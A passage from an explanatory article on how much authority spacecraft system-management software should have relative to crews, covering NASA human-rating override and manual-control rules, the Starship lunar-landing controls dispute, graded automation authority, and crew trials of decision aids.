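Frank argues that small crews "cannot take on all Gateway functions performed by ground today", so their vehicles need more automation. Vera counts about 70 flight controllers on the ground, working across three daily shifts and covering 22 specialisms. Buckland and colleagues also include supporting engineers. They compare 85 experts with a combined 660 years of experience on specific systems to four astronauts with 91 years of relevant work between them.

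These totals exaggerate the gap a little, because the controllers don't all work at once. But astronauts have to sleep too, and the breadth of knowledge is harder to replace than the years. A training expert quoted in the same presentation says that four people with 25 years' experience each could not replace ten people with ten years each at ten different consoles, even though both groups have 100 years in total.

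A Mars crew would probably need this expertise several times. Vera lists 362 anomalies on Apollo's crewed missions. Of these, 35 were significant incidents, about three per mission. On the space station, 33 vehicle incidents required urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. The station has also had 660 alarms, about 29 a year, of a class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury, death or damage.

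At the station's rate, a three-year round trip to Mars would have about five incidents requiring urgent diagnosis. This is only a rough guide. Apollo's missions each lasted less than two weeks, so their daily incident rate was dozens of times higher, and a Mars ship would be unlike either vehicle.

The station's rate also depends on what counts as urgent. In an earlier paper, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues count 18 urgent vehicle incidents among 67 high-priority anomalies between 2002 and 2019. Vera counts 33 among 68. Since the totals are almost identical, the urgent counts probably differ mostly because the incidents were classified differently. The lower count is about one incident a year, or three on a Mars mission.

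Whichever count is right, these incidents do little to support putting a VSM in charge. They needed urgent diagnosis because the cause wasn't clear, and model-based tools such as TEAMS-RT are weakest in such cases. Written procedures may not help much either, since Vera describes them as "one failure deep".

Buckland and colleagues go further, saying it is wrong to assume that AI will address anomalies. They say the same of relying on more reliable engineering, mission control despite the delay, or extra crew training. They think operating without Earth will require progress on all four. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote this in 2022, so their judgement may not be permanent. But in 2025 Vera still listed real-time onboard diagnosis among the technologies that crews lacked, along with ways of combining the results of statistical and rule-based AI.

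The argument from crew size is more convincing for routine work. The VSM in the habitat test made a new power schedule every five minutes, and an astronaut doing that by hand would have little time for anything else. Leaving such work to software would free the crew to investigate unfamiliar faults, where their judgement is likely to be most useful, and they could still keep the final say.

### Faults that don't wait for people

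Some faults cause damage before anyone could respond, wherever the experts are. The 2018 dormancy study measures this with "time to criticality", the time between the first sign of a problem and when it critically affects operations if no human responds. Badger's team compared current systems, mostly those on the space station, with what an empty ship at Mars would need. The table shows some of their estimates.

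| Function | Time to criticality now | Time needed at Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | Milliseconds | Hours to years |
| Fire suppression | Seconds | Hours |
| Hull breach response | Seconds | Hours |
| Controlling which way the ship points | Seconds to minutes | Hours |
| Cabin pressure | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Coolant adjustment | Minutes to hours | Hours |

Nobody can respond to an electrical fault in milliseconds, so a machine has to act first. Engineers have long accepted this, and crewed spacecraft have often used automatic fault recovery during launch and re-entry, when astronauts wouldn't have time to react. The station already responds to many fast faults by itself.

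Speed is therefore a very strong argument for automation, but a weaker one for a VSM. The fastest faults often need only a simple local response, like the power controller's in the habitat test. A fault that takes many hours to become dangerous gives astronauts time to wake up, read the displays and discuss it.

The difficult cases are in between, such as a fault that might become dangerous in a few minutes and require changes to power, cooling and life support together. A local controller can't coordinate all of that, and the crew may not understand the situation in time. A VSM with authority to act would have the clearest advantage here, provided that its diagnosis was correct.

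To gain time without automation, Badger and colleagues also recommend designing the spacecraft so that faults develop more slowly or can't happen at all. Badger sums up the advice as "Make system simple. Get simple software." A spacecraft that contains no toxic gases, for example, doesn't need software to detect and remove them.

### An empty ship, and what changes when people board

The case for autonomy is easiest to accept during dormancy, when no crew is aboard. In the 2018 study, the ship has to run itself for part of a roughly 500-day stay at Mars and then take the crew home. If something goes badly wrong while it is empty, the astronauts may return to a ship they can't use.

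The study examined 12 areas of the spacecraft, from propulsion to robotics, and found that "dormant" is a misleading word for most of them. The flight computers, communications and thermal control would keep running. Life support would change the most because nobody would be breathing the air, but it would still have to keep freezing and condensation from damaging other equipment.

On the space station, people do much of the work that an empty ship would still need. The crew takes samples and makes repairs, while controllers on Earth analyse nearly all of the sensor data. On the empty ship, a VSM would carry out the daily plan, run idle equipment from time to time so that it would still start when needed, and choose which data to send over the limited radio link. It would also lead the response to a fire or leak, and might direct robots to clean up or make repairs. The study therefore calls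 an onboard VSM "a major need".

Badger and colleagues do not give the software unlimited authority. It could act alone or refer the decision to mission control, depending on how soon the fault would become critical and how confident it was in its response. They leave some cases unresolved, such as whether the software should choose for itself or ask mission control when two plans look equally good but have consequences that are hard to quantify.

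In an appendix, Frank and the astronaut Stan Love point out that the study's analysis stops applying when a crew arrives. An empty spacecraft with a problem it can't solve can go into a safe mode, where it turns off everything except essential functions, keeps its temperature and power stable, and waits for instructions. With people aboard, the essential functions include life support and lighting. Life support uses a lot of energy and produces a lot of heat, so the spacecraft has less margin and many more faults become critical.

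Astronauts also make the spacecraft less predictable, because they change the order of planned activities and their consumption is hard to forecast. A planner that worked well for an empty ship might therefore have a poor model of an occupied one.

Some of these changes strengthen the case for software because they leave more to manage and less room for error. Software can also act while the crew is asleep or incapacitated. But astronauts can notice things the sensors miss. They might smell burning from a short circuit, hear a pump rattling before it fails, or look out the window to work out where to point the solar arrays. Love and Frank add that people can sometimes solve complex problems that defeat "brittle" algorithms.

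Frank and Love would have the software offer the crew several courses of action, recommend one and explain its conclusions. It would accept information and directions from the astronauts, and would need their permission for some critical actions. Frank, who wrote a year later of turning the spacecraft into a robot, evidently did not want it to have final authority over every decision. He and Love wrote that how to divide tasks between people and software was still "an open area of study".

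## The case for keeping the crew able to override

Frank and Love wanted onboard software to ask the crew's permission before some critical actions. NASA's safety rules for crewed spacecraft instead allow software to act without asking, but only if the astronauts can overrule it.

NASA (2023) set out this condition in *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA-STD-8719.29). Human-rating is the agency's process for certifying that a space system is acceptably safe to carry people. NASA transferred the requirements unchanged from an earlier directive. Its technical experts commented extensively on the draft, but NASA put off many of their comments to a later revision, which should take account of its Moon and Mars plans and newer kinds of commercial partnership. The wording covers automation in general, so it would apply to a VSM as well as to the conventional software that flies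 with crews today.

### Override and manual control

An override is a crew action that takes precedence over what the software is doing. Manual control goes further, because the crew bypasses the automation and controls the spacecraft directly. NASA defines manual control of flight as the crew's ability to follow any flight path, or point the spacecraft in any direction, that the control system can achieve.

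If a lander's guidance software offers the astronauts three landing sites and they choose one, they make a real decision but still depend on the software for the options. NASA does not count choosing from such a menu as manual control. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance software and command the flight control system directly. The most robust arrangement also gives them an independent flight control system, so that they can still steer if the main one fails.

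Three requirements do most of the work:

| Requirement | What the spacecraft must allow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.9 | Critical functions continue without help from Earth | Covers only functions whose loss would be catastrophic |
| 4.4.2 | The crew can override higher-level software | Does not apply if the switch to manual control would itself be catastrophic |
| 4.5.1 | The crew can control flight path and attitude, meaning the direction the craft points | Does not apply in the atmospheric part of a launch if manual control would bring no benefit |

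NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard, or destroys a major part of the crewed vehicle in a way that could cause such harm.

The override requirement matters most for a VSM. NASA's examples of higher-level software include programs that change a spacecraft's configuration, as a VSM does when it replans after a fault. In the invented eclipse example, the astronauts would need to be able to turn carbon dioxide removal back on after the planner switched it off to save the battery.

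That would not make it a good idea, because the battery would be 183 Wh short again, and the astronauts would need to know this before they intervened. NASA also requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. NASA explains that monitoring means knowing where the vehicle is, what condition it is in and what it is doing. A crew that wants to overrule a planner also needs to know which constraint led to the plan.

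The crew can keep control without a separate switch for every valve. NASA points out that an astronaut probably couldn't work an engine's propellant valves individually, but could use a throttle that moves them together. A VSM could offer similar controls for power or cooling, such as a single command to reduce the electrical load.

### Why NASA wants a person able to step in

NASA calls the crew's control of the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival". This is more a principle than an argument, but NASA gives practical reasons elsewhere in the standard. It expects the crew to improve the system's performance in many scenarios. It also expects astronauts and ground controllers to have more data than an automatic abort system when they decide whether to abandon a launch.

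The strongest reason for keeping a crew override is that it is very difficult to prove that a complex program will never behave dangerously. NASA accepts this and therefore requires some way to limit the harm if a program does.

Duplicate computers are not enough to protect the crew, because computers running the same software can all fail when they meet the same unexpected condition. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) describes this problem, called common-mode failure. The computers may fail all at once or one after another, and restarting them could take longer than the crew has.

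A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Three computers vote on each command, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance (p) of an independent failure during a mission. The vote goes wrong if at least two fail. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance (q) that a flaw in their shared software stops all three. The total chance of losing the system is approximately

3p² + q = 0.000003 + 0.0001 = 0.000103

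or 103 in a million. The shared flaw accounts for 100 of those 103, and more computers with the same software would do nothing about it. A different kind of backup that worked nine times out of ten, whatever the cause of the failure, would reduce the total to about 10 in a million.

The prototype VSM in the habitat test ran identical software on its three flight computers, so the same software fault could affect all three. Orion's independently written backup software guards against this.

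But that backup also shows a gap in the argument for human control. When identical programs fail together, a different program can take over without an astronaut's help. A person is most useful in a failure that neither team of programmers expected, because the crew can do something that isn't in either program if they understand what has happened.

People can also make things worse. NASA requires spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator on board or on the ground, such as pressing the wrong button, even when another part of the system has already failed. That rule may not cover an astronaut who misreads a display and overrides software that was right, because the override is deliberate. For deep-space missions, Bayt sets out a broader requirement that designers prevent human error if they can, then make errors less likely and easier to correct, and finally limit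 the damage.

### Where the rules favour automation

Under Requirement 4.3.9, every function that keeps the crew alive must work independently of Earth. The astronauts could in principle perform all of these functions themselves, but a crew of four is too small to do so in practice, so the spacecraft needs onboard software. The override rule limits that software's authority.

Under the rules, the spacecraft must monitor the rocket during launch and start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because a person might react too late. The crew and ground control must each be able to start an abort as well, in case they notice something the automatic system has missed. The crew must also be able to stop an automatic abort, unless taking over at that moment would be catastrophic.

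Manual steering is less useful early in a launch. For about the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), a rocket has to stay close to a narrow path or aerodynamic forces and heat could destroy it, and a pilot who can only follow the computer's directions adds nothing. NASA therefore allows an exception, but only when engineers have determined that the structural and thermal limits cancel the benefits of manual control.

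Other exceptions follow from physics. Nobody can steer a capsule hanging under passive parachutes, and a station without engines to raise its orbit has no flight path for the crew to control. A powered landing on the Moon is not an exception, so a company that wanted to land astronauts there without manual control would need a waiver, which is formal permission not to meet a requirement.

The exception for overrides is less clear-cut. NASA leaves each programme and its independent technical authorities to decide how to apply the rule and record the result in the certification plan. They can therefore settle the difficult cases before launch, when there is time to analyse them. But this approach could also reward poor design. The more a spacecraft depends on its software from one second to the next, the easier it is to argue that switching the software off would be catastrophic, and the less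 the crew would be able to override.

The separate requirement for manual control closes much of this loophole for flying. The crew's control over power and life support has weaker protection. The crew must be able to operate these systems if doing so would prevent a catastrophe, but NASA decides the level of control separately for each spacecraft. The designers of a VSM for a Mars ship would have to decide how much direct control to give the crew over each function.

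### The rules for deep space

Bayt's document, HEOMD-003, applies to NASA missions beyond low Earth orbit. Revision B took effect on 21 May 2024. It covers crewed landers and surface habitats, but Orion and its rocket remain under the older directive.

The override requirement has nearly the same wording as in the 2023 standard. The manual control requirement is slightly stricter in form, because the exception for launches has moved from the requirement to an explanatory note. This makes little practical difference to a lunar lander, which does not carry its crew up through the Earth's atmosphere.

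In its deep-space rules, NASA aims to make critical functions fully independent of control from Earth, including during emergencies and aborts. But a programme may not need this independence for a hazard that develops slowly while a return vehicle is present. For example, if a lunar station had a slow coolant leak, the crew could board Orion and go home.

That exception would probably do little to help a crew travelling to Mars, since the ship with the leak would probably be their only way back, and home might be months away. The rules are also least complete for Mars. Bayt leaves the requirements for Mars landers, surface systems and transport for NASA to define as its plans develop.

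Gateway was an unusual case under the rules. NASA certifies together all the vehicles that a crew depends on during a mission, although a programme can seek separate certification for some parts. Bayt gives "the Gateway without Orion and crew present" as an example of something NASA could not certify on its own. NASA would have adapted the requirements to the station and combined its certification with those of other programmes.

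To certify the VSM for a station with people inside, engineers would have had to show both that it could run the empty station for the required 21 days and that it worked safely with Orion attached and astronauts able to intervene.

### The dispute over Starship's landing controls

The argument about overrides has become a practical problem for NASA's return to the Moon. SpaceX is developing a version of Starship to take astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface, and Blue Origin is developing a competing lander, Blue Moon. The argument over their controls is about flying the landers, so it involves guidance and landing automation rather than a VSM.

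On 10 March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an audit of both projects (IG-26-004). The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the intent of the manual control requirement. In a passage quoted by the news site ArcaMax, the auditors called manual control a key element of the lander's human-rating and "part of an essential crew survival strategy".

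SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA was already tracking manual control as a risk, and that its records showed the risk getting worse. The auditors were particularly concerned about the critical design review, when engineers normally settle a detailed design before building the final hardware. If NASA and SpaceX had not agreed on a solution by then, the project might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or need a significant late redesign that delayed the mission. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to stay on schedule.

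The auditors did not describe the disagreement between NASA and SpaceX in detail, according to VPK.name's *Отсутствие ручного управления у Starship создаст угрозу американским астронавтам на Луне*, a Russian article about the audit. The phrase "meeting the intent" suggests that SpaceX may be offering the crew some control that NASA considers inadequate. This could be a menu of landing sites or a command to abort, but this is speculation.

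The landing will be difficult. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026), slopes near the lunar south pole can reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Starship is 171 feet (52 metres) tall, and the auditors warned that its momentum could tip it over after touchdown. Its top would be about 7 metres to one side of its base if it leaned at 8 degrees, and about 18 metres at 20 degrees.

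A pilot could steer towards flatter ground during a landing, as Apollo astronauts did under manual control. Software that detects slopes and boulders might do the same, perhaps more accurately. The case for manual control is therefore strongest when the software fails or chooses a bad site. An astronaut would then have to recognise the problem in time to correct it.

Starship's shape makes this harder. The crew cabin is at the top, so the astronauts will need a lift to descend 115 feet (35 metres) to the surface. A pilot that high up would probably depend heavily on cameras and instruments to judge the ground below. Blue Moon's cabin is at the bottom, so its crew will be much closer to the surface and can climb down a ladder.

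Besides manual controls, NASA requires displays, instruments, windows or other tools that show the crew what the spacecraft is doing, and engineers have to test them in a cockpit environment. A lander could have working manual controls and still be too hard to land with them. While the flight controls are working properly, the spacecraft must also score 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which pilots use to rate how easily they can control a vehicle, from 1 (best) to 10. NASA may accept a worse score if the manoeuvre is inherently difficult or a failure has degraded the controls.

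A mistake could leave the crew without help. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* notes that NASA would be unable to rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon after a catastrophic event. The rules require landers to be able to abort a descent without help from Earth, and the goal is for them to be able to do so throughout the descent. An automatic abort might save a crew without manual control, although it would rely on some of the same engines and sensors as the landing.

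### Why Crew Dragon is a weak precedent

NASA and SpaceX had a similar argument about Crew Dragon roughly a decade ago. SpaceX wanted touchscreens with a limited set of flight commands, while NASA wanted something closer to the joysticks of earlier spacecraft, according to an Ars Technica account reproduced on the blog The Silicon Graybeard (2026). Garrett Reisman, a former NASA astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped negotiate a compromise. Crew Dragon has no joystick, but astronauts can fly it by hand using touchscreen controls.

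NASA also gave Crew Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement. The capsule does have manual controls, so the waiver presumably covers situations in which they don't fully meet the requirement.

The auditors doubted that those circumstances apply to Starship. SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried astronauts, so NASA could judge the automation on its record, but the lunar Starship will have no such history. *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026), a news article on the audit, describes Starship as lacking "proven flight heritage" for crewed missions.

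NASA applies similar reasoning to exemptions from the requirement to survive any single failure. Bayt lists previous flight history among the things reviewers should consider when a programme asks for one. A long record in relevant conditions reduces the need for other protection, while unexplained failures increase it. On that basis, an exemption that was reasonable for Dragon could be unreasonable for Starship, even if their software were equally good.

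A capsule approaching a space station can usually stop or back away if something looks wrong, but a lander close to the Moon is burning propellant to hold itself up, so it has to land or abort within a short time. This time limit strengthens the case for a backup, but it also leaves a human pilot less time to take over.

SpaceX has to complete an uncrewed demonstration landing before it lands astronauts on the Moon. That would provide some of the missing evidence about the automatic system, but not as much as years of cargo flights. NASA's original contract required only a "skeleton" version of the lander, which didn't have to take off again. NASA later required it to lift off and fire its engines, but it still doesn't have to reach orbit. It also doesn't have to include the life-support system, airlocks or lift, so it won't weigh the same as the crewed version. And with nobody aboard, the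 demonstration can't test how well an astronaut would land by hand from the cabin.

### SpaceX's position

SpaceX does not appear to have publicly answered the audit's criticism of its manual controls. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) notes that NASA and the companies had said little about their work on the landers. *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds* says SpaceX prefers automated landing, but gives no source for the company's view.

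The closest thing to a reply came later from Jessica Jensen, a SpaceX vice president, in comments reported by Starlust's *Moon landers for Artemis III*. Jensen said the lander's design drew on years of crew and cargo missions to the space station. Jensen also cited SpaceX's work on reusability and the high flight rate of its Falcon 9 rocket, which was launching about every two and a half days.

Falcon 9 boosters routinely use their engines to land without a pilot, which is relevant to the auditors' point about flight history. Few organisations know more about automatic landings than SpaceX, and this record makes it more plausible that the company can build a reliable automatic landing system. However, the boosters land on flat, prepared surfaces, with far better navigation signals than a spacecraft has at the lunar south pole. Their record is weaker evidence of how the system would cope with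 an unfamiliar slope, or of what the crew could do if it failed.

### Blue Moon's undecided design

Blue Origin had not yet made "key decisions" about Blue Moon's manual controls when the auditors wrote their report. This is less serious than an open disagreement, because the company still had time to design the controls into the vehicle.

It may still have that time. *NASA's Human Landing System*, Creech's slides for the 2026 International Astronautical Congress, lists the critical design review for Blue Origin's 2028 landing mission as a future milestone. In October, NASA announced that Blue Origin was adding tests with people operating its systems, partly to help develop training. Such tests could show whether astronauts can fly the lander well, but NASA did not say whether they would cover manual landing.

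### Where the dispute stands

NASA agreed to both of the auditors' recommendations on crew safety. It will review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the lunar landers, and update its analysis of how crews could survive an emergency. Neither commitment requires SpaceX to change its design.

On 18 May 2026, the NASA inspector general's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reported that, after the audit, NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about the crew's ability to override automated systems during descent.

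SpaceX's critical design review should have forced a decision on the matter. In 2024, SpaceNews reported that NASA planned to hold the review in 2025. *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* (Turner, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the date had slipped to August. Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have confirmed that the review took place or announced its result.

The available evidence does not establish whether SpaceX has completed its critical design review. Creech's chart of SpaceX milestones from the last quarter of 2026 onwards does not include the review, possibly because it was already complete. But in 2024 an independent board recommended that the results of propellant-transfer tests in space inform the review, and Creech still listed SpaceX's propellant-transfer demonstration as a future event. SpaceX may therefore have postponed the review, or NASA may have gone ahead without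 those results. The review could also be missing because the chart was simplified.

NASA published revised plans for both landers on 23 October 2026 without mentioning manual control. SpaceX will add two demonstrations of its crew cabin, which could let it try out displays and controls. NASA has not announced a waiver for Starship, a redesign or an agreement that the existing design is good enough.

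Under the new plans, Starship will wait for Orion in Earth orbit, dock with it, and use its own engines to push both vehicles to the Moon. Bayt's definition of a crewed system includes anything attached to the system while a crew is present, so NASA may have to decide how astronauts could take control during that burn as well as during the landing.

In 2027, Artemis III will test docking between Orion and versions of both landers in Earth orbit. NASA expects SpaceX to use its latest general version of Starship, while Blue Origin will fly the crew cabin planned for its lander. The mission won't test a lunar landing under automatic or manual control.

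NASA intends to land astronauts in 2028 and will choose between the companies based on which lander is ready. CNN's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* reports that Administrator Jared Isaacman has promised to send NASA staff to any contractor that breaks the schedule. This pressure makes a late redesign less attractive, as the auditors feared. With two landers, NASA could refuse a waiver and still land astronauts, but only if Blue Moon is ready and its own manual controls are good enough.

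## The case for sharing the work between crew and machine

Supporters of the third view of vehicle system management would give software a different amount of authority over each function and fix the limits before the flight. They start from the observation that control of each function can be decided separately. NASA and SpaceX, for example, could settle their dispute over Starship's landing controls without deciding who should manage the lander's batteries.

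In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Stephanie Anderson (2026) proposes dividing a spacecraft's functions by how critical each one is and what would happen if the AI failed. Life support and navigation would stay under close human supervision, while scientific experiments could be a testing ground for more advanced AI. Eurasia Review adds that each permission should specify which actions the software may take, which reserves it must leave alone and which decisions need new approval. For example, a VSM might be allowed to switch off any experiment for 30 minutes, but not to drain a battery below 70%.

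Setting the limits early gives engineers time to test them, but the engineers must also guess which faults will matter. If they make the limits too tight, the software will not act on a fault it could have fixed.

### Four grades of authority

A simple scale has four grades. The main difference between them is what happens if the crew does nothing.

| Grade | What the software does | If the crew does nothing | Example |
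|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a condition or raises an alarm | Nothing changes | A display shows that carbon in the drinking water is rising |
| Recommends | Proposes an action and waits | Nothing changes | The software offers several routes around a piece of debris |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action, waits for a set time, then does it | The action goes ahead | The VSM gives five minutes' notice before switching off an experiment |
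| Acts and reports | Does it, then notifies the crew | The action has already happened | A power controller cuts off a short circuit |

In Anderson's debris example, the safest detour might add months to the trip, and the crew may see consequences that the software can't account for. A veto differs from an override because it stops an action before it starts. The crew could still need an override at any grade where the software acts.

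A single fault can call for several grades. In the invented eclipse example, the spacecraft loses one of its three battery strings and is 917 Wh short. Isolating the failed string can't wait, so the software should act and report. Switching off the 800 W payload is less urgent, but delay has a price. If the crew takes x minutes to agree, carbon dioxide removal has to stop for longer to make up the lost savings:

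pause = 12.2 + 0.89x minutes

After 20 minutes of indecision, the pause reaches its 30-minute limit and no permitted plan is left. A recommendation would be enough if someone is awake to answer it. If everyone is asleep, it would be safer to give five minutes' notice and a chance to veto, which would lengthen the pause by only about four and a half minutes.

The pause is a better subject for a recommendation. If the payload is switched off immediately, a 15-minute pause doesn't have to begin until 40 minutes into the eclipse. That gives the astronauts plenty of time to point out that two of them are exercising, and to stop exercising.

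Anderson's test, the consequence of failure, doesn't always settle how closely the crew should supervise the software. A hole in the hull threatens everyone aboard, which calls for close supervision, but it can become critical in seconds, which may leave no time to wait for a supervisor. Designers could let the software release extra air immediately, since the crew can reverse that, but leave it to the astronauts to seal off a module that someone may still be inside.

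### When a crew boards an empty spacecraft

When nobody is aboard and there is no link to Earth, nobody can act on a recommendation. The VSM of an empty spacecraft therefore has to act and report in most cases. Its authority has to change when people arrive.

The crew would first need to know what the software has been doing. Eurasia Review proposes a check for when a spacecraft regains contact with Earth. Both sides would establish which commands the spacecraft had carried out or rejected, which permissions had expired and how its equipment was now configured. The crew needs the same check when boarding, because an astronaut who opens a valve without knowing why the VSM closed it could restart a leak.

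Authority could then move to the crew one function at a time. The software would keep control of electrical protection, because nothing else is fast enough. It might recommend experiment schedules instead of setting them. The planner would also need to rank fans and air monitoring above experiments.

Handing control back to the software deserves as much care. If the crew departs with one system still under manual control, nobody is running it. A VSM could withhold confirmation that the spacecraft was ready for dormancy until it had control of every function.

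### Testing crews under delay

NASA has tested the lower two grades with people much more than the upper two. The most controlled of these tests was a habitat study that Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Mission Operations*. In May and June 2012, four crews worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities in a mock-up at Johnson Space Center, supported by eight flight controllers. Each crew's leader was an astronaut who had flown in space. Some runs went to plan. In others, a valve stuck open and a power converter failed, or a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

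The crews first used tools like those on the space station. They then repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with text messaging, electronic procedures that tracked the current step, and software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended what to do. Frank later described these as tools for planning and fault management, but the original list doesn't include a planner like the one in a VSM.

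On a workload scale from 1 to 10, the average rating from crews using the older tools rose from 3.25 at a delay of 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds. With the new tools, their average rating stayed flat or fell slightly. One crew member finished the procedure that the software recommended before mission control's confirmation arrived.

The analysis excluded the shortest delays, which represented the Moon, because their effect couldn't be separated from that of training. The crews always used the new tools second, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although it wouldn't obviously explain why the benefit was greatest at the longest delay. Frank and colleagues also introduced all the tools together, so they couldn't tell which ones helped.

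Crews completed only about one fewer task at the longer delay, whichever tools they had. Frank's team thought the participants had enough spare capacity to try harder, and that delay would hurt performance more on a real spacecraft with more complicated systems.

### Seven months with a water analyser

The space station trial gave astronauts in orbit a decision aid. Frank, McGuire and colleagues (2017) explain why crews need one in *Developing Decision Aids to Enable Human Spaceflight Autonomy*. Astronauts ask mission control for help or approval, often over several exchanges. With a 20-minute delay each way, three questions and answers would take two hours.

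In *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe how software and crew shared the work of running a water analyser. The software tracked when the analyser needed samples, calibration or new parts. Each week the crew used the software to tell the ground which jobs to schedule, and they could reject its suggestions or add others. After each analysis, an astronaut judged whether the analyser had worked properly and consulted the software before calling Houston.

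| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Crew judged whether the analyser had worked properly | 14 of 15 |
| Software recommended the right jobs | 28 of 31 |
| Software detected whether there was a fault | 59 of 59 |
| Software identified the cause of a fault | 2 of 4 |
| Anomaly detector agreed with experts | 52 of 59 |

The 88% success rate that NASA reported for this trial is hard to interpret because the paper's summary gives it as the combined performance of crew and software, while its conclusion gives it as a minimum for the software alone. The figure matches the anomaly detector's score, the lowest in the paper, and is not the share of problems that the astronauts solved.

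The crew judged 14 of the 15 cases correctly, but the analyser had malfunctioned in only four of them, so someone who always answered "fine" would have scored 11. The astronauts caught three of the four malfunctions.

Both of the software's wrong diagnoses came from gaps in its model. In the first case, the station's hot cabin triggered a temperature alert, and the software attributed the alert to the analyser's chiller. In the second, the fault was a bad buffer container, which the engineers had not thought to include in the model. The software and the crew both recommended checking for water leaks.

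Frank reports that crews generally trusted the recommendations and were likely to follow them. They trusted the anomaly detector much less, with some reason. Flight controllers agreed with only five of its ten alarms, and it missed two runs that the analyser had aborted. Its alarms also directed the astronauts to an unusual part of a graph without offering a remedy.

The trial was also small. Managing both systems took the crew at most ten minutes a week. The two systems produced 183 items of data, compared with about 170,000 for the whole station. The astronauts made little use of the laptop tool. It generated dozens of alerts, but the team had no reliable way to check which were right.

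### One action, 59 commands

In the trials with an experiment rack, by contrast, a person decided when to start and conventional automation did the rest. In *AMO EXPRESS*, Stetson, Haddock and colleagues describe scripts that checked each device's state before sending it a command and checked the result afterwards. A single operator action triggered 57 commands by their count and 59 by Frank's.

The scripts ran in stages, and each stage had to succeed before the next began. The operator could pause between stages to check progress. If the scripts detected a problem they could not correct, such as a power switch that someone had to flip by hand, they displayed the action needed and waited up to ten minutes. If nobody acted, they stopped and returned an error code. Stetson and colleagues also cut the data that an operator had to watch to 23 status items.

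Ground controllers started the first trial, and astronauts could start and monitor the second. For a third, Allen, Elkins and colleagues (2021, *AMO-EXPRESS-2.5*) designed a simulated rack so they could introduce faults instead of waiting for real ones. The scripts could not recover from some of these faults, so the crew would have to respond.

The astronauts would also choose when to run the activity. A scheduling tool would mark free time in green, possible conflicts in yellow and forbidden times in grey, with an explanation for each grey block. A crew would need the same kind of explanation before overruling a VSM's planner.

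### How Gateway's crews would have kept control

Gateway's crews would have taken over a station that had been running itself for months. *When the Eyes Don't Have It* (Badger, Hollaway and Taylor, 2020) says these long uncrewed periods required major changes to the usual relationship between people and automation, and covers the design and testing of the crew's interactions with the station's system managers.

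The hierarchy of managers would have made the station easier to understand, because the crew could have consulted a module manager that had already connected related faults, instead of working out for themselves how separate alarms were related.

The proposed "autonomy dial" would have let the crew restrain the VSM. In terms of the four grades, turning it down would have moved the VSM from acting to recommending. The crew could then have compared its proposals with their own ideas before giving it more authority.

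Questioning a proposed schedule is harder than blocking it, because a schedule that satisfies dozens of constraints rarely has a single reason behind it, and a complete list of the constraints would be useless in an emergency. An astronaut would probably learn more by asking what would happen if a particular machine stayed on. The planner could work this out by solving the problem again with that machine kept on.

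### Assistants for Mars crews

Vera's mid-2025 slides on Mars missions also favour sharing the work. Astronauts would act as sensors and flexible problem solvers, giving their observations and hypotheses to AI that analyses the spacecraft's data, while mission control would handle everything that isn't urgent. Vera lists this exchange between crew and AI as a gap in current technology, along with ways for a crew to inhibit autonomous systems, so engineers had not fully solved the problem of restraining those systems five years after Badger's paper.

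UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes research on a spacewalk assistant that could run in a spacecraft or a spacesuit. The assistant combines expert knowledge, physical models and several AI agents, and the researchers want it to explain its advice. It could reduce the need to wait for guidance from Earth, but the description doesn't include results with crews.

Anderson surveyed potential users in June and July 2025. Of the 123 people in NASA's astronaut office and its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions, 25 completed the survey. About three in ten of them had flown in space. No respondent preferred fully autonomous AI. The most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly all wanted the crew always to be able to override the AI.

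Depending on the scenario, up to 92% of respondents wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99% of the time. Neither the scheduling nor the diagnosis in the water-analyser trial met that standard. Up to 84% wanted the AI to explain its decisions fully. One respondent, however, would be more comfortable with a system that outperformed humans, even if it couldn't always explain its decisions. Another wanted engineers to freeze the software before launch, so that the crew would fly with the same version they had trained with.

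The respondents volunteered, so they may have stronger opinions about AI than their colleagues. The survey also measured preferences, and the arrangement a crew prefers may not be the safest. But astronauts may ignore a system they distrust, as they ignored the anomaly detector.

### Is someone who always agrees really deciding?

A critic could say that the work isn't really shared if astronauts nearly always accept the software's advice, because the software is then in charge and the crew's approval is a formality. The case of the bad buffer container supports this objection, because the crew repeated a wrong recommendation.

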